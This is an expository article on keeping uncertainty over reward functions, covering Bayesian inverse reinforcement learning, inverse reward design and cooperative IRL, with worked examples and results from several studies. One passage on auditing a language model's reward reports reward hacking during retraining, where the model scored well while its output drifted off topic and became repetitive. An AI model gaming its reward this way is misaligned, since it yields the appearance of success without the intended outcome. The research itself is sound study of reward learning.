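# Keeping uncertainty over reward functions: Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, inverse reward design and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

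## Why the evidence leaves the reward open, and when that matters

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer gives a machine a reward function, which scores outcomes with numbers, and the machine searches for behaviour that earns a high score. In the inverse problem, the machine observes behaviour and infers the reward function. Rudolf Kalman posed an early version for control systems in 1964, economists took up similar questions in the 1970s, and Stuart Russell defined the problem for machine learning in 1998. Engineers use it to teach machines jobs that people can do but cannot easily score, such as driving. It can also help a machine learn what a person values, so that it can be useful to them.

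More than one reward function can usually explain the same behaviour. Three methods therefore keep a probability distribution over the candidate reward functions instead of choosing one. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (2007) derives the distribution from a person's actions. Inverse reward design (2017) derives it from a reward function that a designer wrote down, possibly wrongly. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (2016) is a game between a person and a machine in which only the person knows the reward.

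### A walk to work

Suppose a woman walks to work. From home she can go along a street with a bakery or along a canal, or stay where she is. Either route brings her to the office one step later, where she remains. She always takes the bakery street.

A Markov decision process is a model of a task like this one. It consists of states (home, bakery street, canal, office), actions, the chances of moving between states, and a reward. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The value of a policy is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards counting for less: every step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, here 0.9. Starting from home, the value of her policy is

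V = R(home) + 0.9 × R(bakery) + 8.1 × R(office).

The 8.1 is the sum of 0.81, 0.729 and so on, because she reaches the office at the second step and stays there. The formula for the canal route's value is the same, with R(canal) in place of R(bakery), and staying at home forever has value 10 × R(home). A policy is optimal if no other has a higher value.

An observer cannot see her true reward, the reward function that expresses what she wants. If the observer assumes that she chooses perfectly, her behaviour shows that R(bakery) is at least R(canal) and that R(bakery) + 9 × R(office) is at least 10 × R(home). Many reward functions satisfy both inequalities. She may care only about reaching the office, or she may like the smell of bread or be afraid of the water.

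### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Several reward functions can fit the same evidence, in some cases no matter how much of it an observer collects. Researchers call this reward ambiguity, or partial identifiability. The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and therefore fits any behavior. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which gave the first algorithms for the problem, called the existence of a large set of fitting rewards "degeneracy" and treated it as a key issue throughout.

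The choice of units is another source of ambiguity, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every state's reward, doesn't change which policy is best. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to counting in dollars or cents. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for the same four states describe the same preferences.

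A less obvious transformation, potential shaping, changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here Φ, the potential, assigns any number to each state. Suppose Φ is 10 on the bakery street and zero elsewhere. Stepping onto the street now earns a bonus of 9, and leaving it one step later subtracts 10, which the discount turns into 9, so the two cancel. Along any path, every potential except the starting state's is added once and subtracted once, so only the starting state's potential remains. Since all policies start from the same place, their values all shift by the same amount and keep their order. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that rescaling and shaping always preserve the optimal policy, and that any other change to the reward can make it suboptimal in some task.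 Within a single task, there are usually other changes that preserve it too.

Some of that freedom comes from places the person never visits. Her walks put an upper limit on the canal's reward, since she would go there if it were better than the bakery street, but no lower limit. She would take the same route whether the canal were worth −1 or −1,000. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that if the person sometimes tries every action, her behaviour leaves the reward completely unconstrained only in states that cannot be reached from the start. If she always acts optimally, the reward can vary greatly wherever she does not go, provided that no route she passes up becomes better than the one she takes. This is a problem for a machine meant to avoid harm, because competent people keep away from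 disasters and so give few demonstrations of how bad they are.

### What more data can settle

Part of an observer's doubt is ordinary sampling error. Taking the bakery street on three mornings might be a coincidence, but doing so on three hundred is a habit. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) proved that for rewards built as weighted sums of known features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Their error measure counts differences in the weights only to the extent that behaviour can reveal them. In a fixed environment, no number of demonstrations can rule out shaping or changes to the reward in unvisited places.

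Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how much remains open even when the observer knows the whole policy exactly. They assume a person who usually takes the better action but sometimes errs. A rationality coefficient β expresses how reliably she picks the better option, with zero meaning at random. Choose any function v on the states. Then the reward

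R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′)

makes the observed policy π exactly what such a person would follow, and v comes out as the value of following it. (P gives the chances of reaching each next state s′, and the sum runs over those states.) A count of unknowns gives the same result. In a town with 100 places and 4 actions in each, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300 independent ones, because the four probabilities at each place must add up to one. One hundred numbers stay free, one for each place.

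A choice reflects both the immediate reward and the future rewards it makes possible, and evidence from a changed environment can separate the two. Cao and colleagues prove that if two people share a reward but differ in their discount rates, or face sufficiently different chances of moving between states, their policies together determine the reward up to a constant. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a maze that walks to a square x by a route that crosses a square y. Its path doesn't show whether y is worth anything, but moving the walls reveals that the agent prefers y when x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four. They call the uncertainty that such experiments remove "experimental", and the uncertainty about units and the all-zero reward "representational". An experimenter who could rearrange a world of d states at will would need only on the order of log(d/ε) experiments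 to find every reward to within ε, apart from the units. The procedure first finds the best and worst states, then has the agent choose between each remaining state and gambles over those two, varying the gamble until the agent is indifferent.

Few observers can control a person's surroundings in that way, so it is easier to use a different kind of evidence. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who compares short stretches of behaviour and makes mistakes more often when the two are close in value. Unlimited comparisons of this kind would determine the reward for every possible move. Perfect comparisons would reveal less, because they give only a ranking, whereas the frequency of mistakes also indicates the size of the difference. This advantage depends on the mistakes following the assumed pattern.

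### When the ambiguity is harmless

A machine can copy the woman's commute without determining whether she likes bread. More generally, Skalse and colleagues state that ambiguity does no harm if every reward that fits the evidence leads to the same result in the intended use. Abbeel and Ng relied on this principle in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy that matches the expert's average amount of each feature has the same value as the expert's policy, whatever the weights are. A learner can therefore perform nearly as well as the expert without recovering the expert's reward.

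The test fails once the world changes. Suppose that a delivery van blocks the bakery street one morning in ten, and that she must pick her route before she knows whether it is there. The street's reward might be 1 whether it is clear or blocked, 2 when clear and −8 when blocked, or, if she enjoys watching the unloading, 0 when clear and 10 when blocked. All three give the street an average worth of 1, so her choices cannot distinguish them. If roadworks then bring the van every second morning, the averages become 1, −3 and 5. Skalse and colleagues prove a strong version of this for environments where the chances of moving between states differ from those in training. For any average worth, some reward gives that worth in the new environment and still fits the training behaviour perfectly. The result requires rewards that can depend on where a move ends up, as in the van example.

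In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that a wrong reward may do no harm when the purpose is imitation, but may do harm when the purpose is to learn what a person really wants. For the second purpose, they expect the ambiguity about the reward to be irreducible, except possibly in very narrow domains.

### Choosing one reward, or keeping them all

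Early methods resolved the ambiguity with a rule. Ng and Russell first wrote down the condition for a reward to fit. In matrix form, with P_π for the moves under the person's policy and P_a for the moves under some other action a, it is

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

In words, she never gains by departing from her policy for one step. From the rewards that fit, their maximum-margin rule then picks the one that gives her actions the largest total advantage over the next-best actions. The rule usually includes a penalty that pushes the reward in most states towards zero. The idea is that the chosen reward best explains her behaviour.

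On the walk to work, with rewards limited to between −1 and 1 and no penalty, the rule gives +1 to the bakery street and the office and −1 to home and the canal. Nothing she did shows that the canal deserves the lowest possible reward; 0.9 would fit her behavior equally well. The rule produces a definite answer by guessing an extreme value where the evidence leaves the reward open, and a machine that receives only that answer can't tell which parts are guesses.

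The alternative is to represent the ambiguity, which Ramachandran and Amir argued for in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) with a small example. From a state s1, the expert's preferred action leads back to s1 with probability 0.4 and to s2 or s3 with probability 0.3 each. An expert who keeps returning to s1 may be trying to reach any of the three states. Their method gives each candidate reward function a probability and updates it with each observed action. The resulting distribution is called the posterior over rewards. They also prove that when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's method amounts to reporting the most probable reward under a prior that favours rewards near zero. When the posterior has three separate peaks, as in the example, any one of them represents it poorly.

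### Why the average is often enough

An agent that keeps the whole distribution over reward functions often behaves identically to one that does not. The reason is algebraic, and Ramachandran and Amir give it as their Theorem 3.

The value of a policy satisfies V = R + γP_πV: the reward now, plus the discounted value of wherever the policy leads. Solving for V gives

V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R.

The matrix in front of R depends on the policy and the task but not on the reward. So the value at any state s is a weighted sum of rewards, w(s, π) · R, where the weights are the discounted numbers of visits that the policy is expected to make to each state. For the walk to work they are 1 for home, 0.9 for the bakery street, 0 for the canal and 8.1 for the office. Averaging over the candidate rewards leaves the weights alone:

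E[w(s, π) · R] = w(s, π) · E[R].

Every policy's expected value under uncertainty about the reward equals its value under the mean reward, which is the average of the candidate reward functions weighted by their probabilities. The same policy is therefore best by either measure, so an agent that maximises expected value can replace its entire distribution over reward functions with the mean reward without losing any expected value.

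Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem more broadly, for the expected loss against the ideal policy under any p-norm. The broader statement holds when p = 1, because the loss is then a plain sum over states. For larger p, the loss also depends on whether bad outcomes in different states occur together, and the mean-reward policy may not be best. The argument here needs only the version for expected value.

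*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) extends the result to a robot that first watches a person and then works alone. In the paper's example, the person makes two office items, and her choice reveals something about θ, where a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If she makes two staples, the robot concludes that θ is between 0 and 1/3, with all values equally likely. It then acts as though θ were 1/6. Offered 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, it makes the staples, which have an expected worth of 75.

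Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that the usual argument for ignoring uncertainty about rewards assumes the robot will get no more information. That assumption fails when a person can switch the robot off, because the person's choice gives the robot information about the reward.

### A roll, a cake and a question

Suppose a machine is fetching the woman's lunch from the bakery. Option A is a plain roll and option B is a walnut cake. Under one reward function, she loves walnuts and the cake is worth 10 to her. Under the other, walnuts make her ill and the cake is worth −4. The roll is worth 2 under both, and the evidence so far makes the two reward functions equally likely. The machine may be able to phone her first, which would reduce the reward by 0.5, and she will answer truthfully.

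| Choice | If she loves walnuts | If they make her ill | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: roll | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B: cake | 10 | −4 | 3 | −4 |
| Ask, then choose | 9.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

Without the phone, an agent that maximises the average buys the cake, which is worth 3 on average, against 2 for the alternative. An agent that was certain the cake was worth 3 would do the same. The even chance of making her ill affects the decision only through the average.

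The distribution matters again if the agent is cautious or can get more information. An agent that judges each option by its worst case buys the roll. This is the simplest form of risk-averse planning, which means choosing actions that do acceptably under unfavourable candidate rewards and not only on average. If the averaging agent can phone, it does so because it expects 5.5 from calling, and it would give up as much as 3 in reward for the answer. An agent that held only the mean reward would have no reason to call, because it would have no uncertainty about the reward to resolve.

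A cautious agent does not always seek more information. The strict worst-case agent would not phone even if it could, because bad news would leave it with 1.5, while the roll guarantees 2.

The averages also depend on the scale of each reward function, which behaviour may not reveal. If every number under the second reward function is doubled, so that the roll is worth 4 and the cake −8, that function taken alone still ranks every choice as before. But the roll now averages 3 and the cake 1, so the averaging agent switches from the cake to the roll. Adding a constant or a shaping term to one candidate would not change the agent's choice, because it moves all options equally. Rescaling is harmless when there is only one reward function, but averaging several requires a common unit, which has to come from assumptions about how large rewards can be or how reliably the person chooses.

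## Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning: from observed behaviour to a distribution over rewards

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible reward functions, and updates it with each action a person takes. The update requires a rule that gives the probability of each action under each reward function. Ramachandran and Amir's rule assumes that the person, whom they call the expert, is trying to maximise total reward rather than, for example, exploring. It also assumes that the expert's policy stays the same over time, so each choice depends only on the current state. For a given reward function, the probability of a series of actions is then the product of the probabilities of the individual actions.

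The rule itself is

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q\*(s, a, R)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s, a′, R)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in state s. Q\* is the total discounted reward from taking an action now and acting optimally afterwards, and β is the rationality coefficient. A person who follows this rule is "Boltzmann-rational": better actions are more likely, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Bayes' theorem multiplies the probability of the observed actions by the prior and rescales the results so that they add up to one, which gives the posterior over rewards.

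The 2007 paper treats the denominator as a constant and drops it, although the denominator depends on the reward function. Without it, a reward function that made every action more valuable would seem to explain any behaviour better. Later work and the example below keep the denominator.

### An update at a fork

Suppose the woman who walks to work comes to a fork on a Sunday walk. Under reward function A, turning left is worth 2 and turning right is worth 0. A′ gives the two turns the same values as A, but the functions differ on a quarry she never visits, which is worth 0 under A and −100 under A′. Under B, turning right is worth 2 and turning left is worth 0. The three functions are equally likely at first, and β is 1.

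She turns left, which has probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, under A and A′, and 0.12 under B. After rescaling, the posterior is about 0.47 for A, 0.47 for A′ and 0.06 for B. If she turns left on three walks, it becomes 0.499, 0.499 and 0.001.

The data soon rule out B, but they never distinguish A from A′. If the prior had made A′ ten times less likely than A, A′ would still be ten times less likely after a thousand walks, because the learner's beliefs about the quarry come entirely from the prior.

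The rationality coefficient β determines how much each walk changes the probabilities. With β at 0.1, a single left turn leaves B with a probability of 0.29 instead of 0.06, because someone that erratic might well have turned left by mistake. With β at zero, her walks carry no information about her reward function.

### Choosing a prior

Ramachandran and Amir suggest priors for different kinds of task. If nothing is known about the rewards, a uniform prior can treat all values between −Rmax and Rmax as equally likely in every state. If most states probably have rewards near zero, a Gaussian or Laplace prior fits better because both peak at zero. For tasks with a goal to reach, they propose a Beta prior, which puts most of its weight near the two ends of the range, so each state's reward is probably either high or low.

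The Laplace prior links the method to Ng and Russell's algorithm. Its logarithm gives the same penalty that their algorithm uses, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the rewards.

These priors treat each state separately. An Ising prior, borrowed from the physics of magnets, also links neighbouring states:

P(R) ∝ exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s)).

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states, and a negative J makes their rewards tend to agree. Ramachandran and Amir tested this Ising prior on simulated adventure games, in which a player looks for treasure in a dungeon and neighbouring states differ in one fact, such as whether a door is locked. It recovered the rewards more accurately than the uniform and Gaussian priors did. A prior that links states can use evidence from states the expert visits to estimate rewards in states the expert avoids, provided the assumed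 link is real.

### PolicyWalk

With three candidates, anyone can work out the posterior by hand. With a continuous range of rewards in each of a hundred states, there is no formula for it. Ramachandran and Amir therefore draw samples with a random walk through the space of reward functions, designed to spend more time where the posterior is higher. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, works on a grid of reward functions:

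1. Start at a random reward function R and compute its optimal policy π.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward function on the grid at random, which changes R slightly.
3. Work out the value of every action under the new rewards, assuming that π continues afterwards. This is cheap, because with π fixed the values are weighted sums of the rewards.
4. If some action now beats the one that π recommends, π is no longer optimal. Repair it, which usually takes only a few steps because the rewards have barely changed.
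5. Move to the new reward function if its posterior is higher. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old one.
6. Go back to step 2.

Step 5 uses only a ratio of posterior probabilities, so there is no need to compute the constant that makes the posterior sum to one. The average of the sampled reward functions estimates the posterior mean, which is enough to find the policy with the highest expected value.

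A random walk like this can take a very long time to cover the space. For a uniform prior, Ramachandran and Amir prove that the number of steps needed grows only as N² log(1/ε), where N is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. Their proof requires Rmax to shrink in proportion to 1/N. Without this condition, the bound contains exp(4βN·Rmax/(1 − γ)), which is e⁴⁰⁰⁰ for 100 states, rewards of up to 1, β = 1 and γ = 0.9.

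They say that the condition "is not really a restriction", because one can multiply the mean reward by a constant afterwards without changing the optimal policy. But the likelihood depends on β times Q\*, so dividing all rewards by ten while β stays fixed has the same effect as dividing β by ten, which means assuming a noisier expert. At the fork, the values would become 0.2 and 0, and one left turn would leave B at 0.29. Scaling the mean back up does not recover the lost evidence. Raising β tenfold would recover it, but would also bring back the exponential.

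The 2007 experiments used random tasks of 10 to 1,000 states and two imperfect simulated experts, one that had learned its policy by trial and error but stopped a little early, and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. PolicyWalk came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost less value. Their algorithm assumes an optimal expert, so some of that gain may come from allowing for mistakes rather than from keeping a distribution over rewards.

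### Working backwards from values

PolicyWalk has to keep an optimal policy up to date for every reward function it considers, and this becomes expensive as tasks grow. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by reversing the calculation. Going from rewards to optimal values means solving the whole task, but going from values to rewards takes one line:

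R(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) max Q\*(s′, a′).

Their algorithm, ValueWalk, proposes a set of values and derives the rewards from them. It then calculates how probable the rewards are under the prior and how probable the person's actions are given the values. A correction factor accounts for the change of variables. With a softened maximum, every step is a smooth calculation, so the algorithm can also use gradients to propose distant but plausible candidates. On small grids, it produced the same posterior as PolicyWalk much faster. The table gives the seconds of computing time per effectively independent sample.

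| Method | Grid of 9 squares | Grid of 36 squares | Grid of 144 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| PolicyWalk with gradients | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |

In the smallest grid, the expert always heads for a corner that ends the episode, where the true reward is 10. Under the posterior, that corner could be good or mildly bad, because the expert might have been going there to escape something worse. It could be bad only if other squares were bad too. The full posterior includes this dependence between squares, which is lost if one looks only at each square's average reward.

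ValueWalk is still slow on larger problems, taking 2 to 19 hours to learn simulated control tasks such as landing a spacecraft. AVRIL, which Alex Chan and Mihaela van der Schaar published in 2021, took one to five minutes. However, it keeps only a single estimate of the values, which makes its distribution over rewards much too narrow.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aim for speed without that overconfidence. Their method, QVIRL, trains a neural network to output a mean and a standard deviation for the optimal value of each action in each state. The network also places each state-action pair in an abstract space, where pairs that lie close together get correlated values. These outputs define one large Gaussian distribution over values, which the one-line formula turns into a distribution over rewards. The formula includes a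 maximum, and the larger of two Gaussian quantities is not Gaussian, so the method approximates it by another Gaussian, one pair of actions at a time. Training adjusts the network to make the expert's actions likely without straying far from the prior.

Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL on 100 random grids of 64 squares, each with five demonstrations of five steps, and used ValueWalk's samples as the reference. QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of squares, compared with 89% for ValueWalk and 52% for AVRIL. They also scored the policies that were best for each method's mean reward, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best possible policy gets 100. QVIRL's policies scored 71, ValueWalk's 75 and AVRIL's −22.

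They also tried risk-averse planning, choosing policies by their average result under the worst tenth of candidate rewards. With QVIRL, this raised the worst-tenth result only slightly, from 49.0 to 49.7, and lowered the score under the true reward from 71 to 67. With ValueWalk's more accurate posterior, it raised the worst-tenth result from 59.9 to 62.1 and left the score under the true reward at about 75. The policy that was optimal for the true reward had a worst-tenth result of −4, because it did not avoid squares that the demonstrations had never reached.

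QVIRL is the first Bayesian method of this kind to learn from raw screen images. After 20 demonstrations, it scored 19.7 at the video game Pong and 701 at Space Invaders. This is close to IQ-Learn, a strong method that keeps only one estimate, which scored 20.0 and 740. A learner can also use the posterior to choose where to request the next demonstration. On the grids, QVIRL learned almost as much as ValueWalk from up to 30 such requests, while AVRIL stopped improving after ten.

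### Recovering a language model's reward

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, used the same approach to infer what a language model had been trained to do. They trained a copy of each of several small models, of up to 8 billion parameters, to write less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the reward model. They then tried to recover that reward from the outputs alone. The original and the copy each wrote a continuation of about 20 tokens for each prompt, and the method treated the copy's text as the preferred one. The Boltzmann rule applies as in the fork example, with two texts in place of two turns. The unknown reward is a weighted sum of features that the language model computes from the text.

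The evidence came in five rounds, and each round's posterior became the next round's prior. For a model with a billion parameters, the posterior narrowed every round and the predicted preferences became more accurate. Bou and colleagues then used the mean reward from each round to retrain the original model. With the round-one reward, training was unstable and led to reward hacking, meaning that the model scored well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Its output went off topic, became repetitive and ended abruptly. With the rewards from rounds two to five, toxicity fell about as much as it did with the real classifier.

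Bou and colleagues take the posterior's narrowing as evidence that the ambiguity is shrinking. They say that conflicting evidence would widen the posterior, but in their set-up it cannot widen if each round's fit has converged. Each pair of texts increases a weight's precision (one divided by its variance) by an amount proportional to the average of p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that the first text is preferred. This amount is positive whichever text is preferred, so even randomly labelled pairs would narrow the posterior. In one comparison, five rounds gave a far narrower posterior than a single round but similar accuracy.

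A narrowing posterior shows that the data are ruling out candidate rewards, if the assumed features and choice rule are right. Accuracy on new pairs and the retraining test are better evidence that the reward is correct. The retraining test relied on the true reward, which an auditor of a real system would not know.

### When the model of the person is wrong

Suppose the woman at the fork much prefers the right-hand path but wrongly believes it is closed. Her true reward function is B, but after three walks the learner gives B a probability of 0.001, and every further walk lowers that probability.

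In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study this kind of mistake, where the learner is wrong about the options a person had. Suppose a shopper can't judge the cheaper of two products on its merits and buys the one in the flashy package. A robot that doesn't know she couldn't judge the cheaper product will conclude that she likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, her choice is the worst, under her true reward, of the options the robot thinks she had, and the robot moves strongly towards the opposite reward.

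Short-sightedness causes similar errors. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a person who looks at most four steps ahead in a grid with a nearby reward at the bottom and another at the top. The person goes to the bottom because the top reward is too far away for them to consider. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one. Across their tests, assuming the wrong model of the person hurt inference far more than the irrationality itself. When the learner knew which bias the person had, the bias sometimes made the reward easier to infer.

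Some errors in the assumed model of behaviour are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a learner with unlimited data and the Boltzmann rule finds a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the person takes each action at least occasionally and the best ones most often. The person's mistakes don't have to follow the Boltzmann pattern. The reward ranks all policies correctly only if they do, although the learner's β may be wrong. A learner that assumes a perfect expert can't tolerate any error in that assumption. These results all assume unlimited data. With only a few observations, a wrong β makes the posterior too confident or too vague, as the fork showed.

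Errors in the discount factor are a bigger problem. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate proved that any such error, however small, can put the inferred reward about 0.5 or more from the true reward, on a scale where 0 means the two rank policies identically and 1 means they are opposites. The same holds for errors about how actions lead to new states.

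The reason is potential shaping. A learner that assumes γ = 0.90 can't detect a bonus of 9,000 for stepping onto the bakery street followed by a penalty of 10,000 for leaving it, because the discounted penalty cancels the bonus. If the woman's discount factor is really 0.91, the penalty outweighs the bonus by 100 on each visit. A prior that makes huge rewards unlikely should give such cases little weight, but the theorem does not establish how much that would help.

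Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also show that a tiny, deliberately chosen error in the model of the person can cause an enormous error in the inferred reward, but they argue that such errors are unlikely in practice. If the person's choices respond smoothly enough to the reward, so that raising an option's reward never makes the person less likely to choose it, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model.

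Hong and colleagues tested this with real people by having ten players land a simulated spacecraft. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred reward fell steadily as the researchers changed their model of the player from a near-perfect pilot to one more like the real players.

The two sets of results are compatible, because Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data. This rules out the shaping terms that cause the discount problem. In the landing game, the only unknown in the reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate object that the assumption fails in most real cases, and that the squared distance between two rewards can be tiny even when they rank all policies in opposite orders.

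### Inferring the mistakes as well

Behaviour alone is not enough to infer a person's errors together with their reward, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, which turns the reward into a policy. Any reward fits any behaviour given a suitable planner. The woman who turns left may like the left path and plan well, she may like the right path and always choose the worst option, or she may turn left regardless of what she likes. Watching her in new places doesn't necessarily help, because each explanation can be extended to cover what she does there.

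Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour isn't enough to identify their reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and its reward. Any such program also yields the person's policy, and a few more lines can turn that policy into a planner that ignores rewards. The empty explanation, which uses this planner, is therefore always about as short as the shortest one. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes only a few more lines, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite.

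They also conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is much longer than the empty ones, because it has to record human biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If brains do contain something like a reward and a planner, the shortest description of behaviour might include them. But the reversed explanation would then tie with the sensible one for simplicity. The tie would not matter for predicting what she does next, but it would matter for acting on her wishes.

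People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. The Boltzmann rule is one such assumption. It rules out the possibility that the woman hates the path she keeps choosing, which could not be ruled out just by observing more of her walks.

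## Inverse reward design: treating the written reward as evidence, and planning cautiously

A designer can write down a reward function instead of providing demonstrations. The machine may still need to infer what the designer wants, because designers usually test a reward function on a few tasks and adjust it until the machine behaves well on those. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) give the example of Alice, an engineer whose robot has to reach a target. She expects only grass and dirt on the way, so she rewards speed and penalises grass. When the robot later comes to a stretch of lava, nothing in her reward function keeps it from driving in.

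The reward Alice wrote is a proxy, which may differ from the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the proxy as evidence about what she wants, not as its definition. They assume that designers tend to write proxies that lead to behavior with high true reward in the training environment the designers have in mind. Inverse reward design uses this assumption to infer a posterior over true rewards from the proxy and the training environment.

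### From the proxy to a posterior

Suppose that the reward for a path is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on grass. Let w be the weights of one candidate for the true reward, and let φ̃ be the average features of the paths that the robot takes in the training environment when it follows the proxy. The probability that Alice writes this proxy is then

P(proxy | w) = exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w).

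This is the Boltzmann rule again, except that Alice now chooses among proxies instead of turns at a fork, and β measures how reliably she picks a good proxy. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy she could have written. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior as before.

For example, suppose each step has a reward of −1, and the robot can reach the target in two steps across grass or four steps on dirt. Alice either doesn't mind the grass or dislikes it enough to subtract another 2 per step, and both are equally likely at first. The dirt route is worth −4 to her. The grass route is worth −2 if she doesn't mind grass and −6 if she does. She can write either of two proxy rewards, one for each route, and she writes the one that sends the robot along the dirt. With β at 1, she would do this with probability 0.88 if she minds grass and 0.12 if she doesn't, so the posterior probability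 that she minds is 0.88.

With two proxies, Z(w) has two terms. A real designer could choose any combination of weights, and predicting the robot's behavior under each one requires solving a separate planning problem. Z(w) can't be left out of the calculation because, like the denominator in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, it depends on the candidate reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose two approximations. The first draws a random sample of proxies, solves the planning problem for each, and adds up only those terms. They found that including the candidate w itself among the proxies helped. The second replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over all the paths the robot could take in training, raised to the power β. This amounts to running the robot on the proxy in the training environment, pretending that an expert gave β demonstrations with the same average features,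 and applying ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot counts more demonstrations when it trusts the designer more.

Under either method, the proxy affects the posterior only through the behaviour it produces in training. The assumption behind this protects the robot from Alice's oversights, but it also makes the robot ignore her deliberate warnings about things absent from training. If she had given lava a weight of −100 but trained the robot where there was none, the posterior would be the same as if she had forgotten lava.

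### Lava and gold

Suppose the trained robot can take either a short path of three steps, one of them on lava, or a detour of six steps on dirt. Each step still gives a reward of −1. Under the prior, the extra weight for lava is −5, 0 or +5, with equal probability. No path in training crossed lava, so Alice's proxy is equally likely under all three weights, and each keeps its probability of one third.

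| Lava weight | Short path | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | −8 | −6 |
| 0 (the proxy) | −3 | −6 |
| +5 | 2 | −6 |
| Average | −3 | −6 |
| Worst case | −8 | −6 |

A robot that takes the proxy literally crosses the lava. A robot that has the full posterior and maximises expected value also crosses it, because it acts on the mean reward, which here equals the proxy. Only a robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour.

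The same robot would also walk around a pot of gold it had never seen in training. Changing the +5 to +500 would raise the short path's average to 162 but leave its worst case at −8. The robot's safety also depends on someone having included a low enough weight in the prior. If the lowest weight allowed were −2, the short path's worst case would be −5 and the cautious robot would cross the lava.

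### Which worst case, and compared with what

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues planned with a sample of reward functions from the posterior and tried two ways of planning for the worst case. The robot can judge each whole path by the one sampled reward function that gives that path the lowest total reward, or it can use the lowest reward that any sampled function gives at each step.

The results differ when a path crosses more than one unfamiliar terrain. Suppose the short path has one step on lava and one on ice, and either lava is worth −5 and ice +5, or the reverse. If the robot judges the path as a whole, the path is worth −3 under both reward functions, so the robot takes it. If the robot judges each step separately, it counts both lava and ice as −5, which makes the path worth −13, so it takes the detour.

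In a preliminary comparison, the step-by-step version was much more robust than the whole-path version. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this is because their samples of reward functions were small and approximate. The whole-path version protects the robot only if a single sampled reward function gives a low weight to every dangerous terrain, whereas the step-by-step version works if each dangerous terrain has a low weight in at least one of the sampled functions.

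Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. In the lunch example, the worst-case agent chose the roll, worth 2, over the cake, worth 10 or −4. If we instead measure both options relative to the cake, we subtract 10 under the first reward function and add 4 under the second, so the cake is worth 0 under both and the roll is worth −8 or 6. The averaging agent still buys the cake, but now the worst-case agent does too. Behaviour can't reveal where zero should be, so a cautious planner has to choose a reference point.

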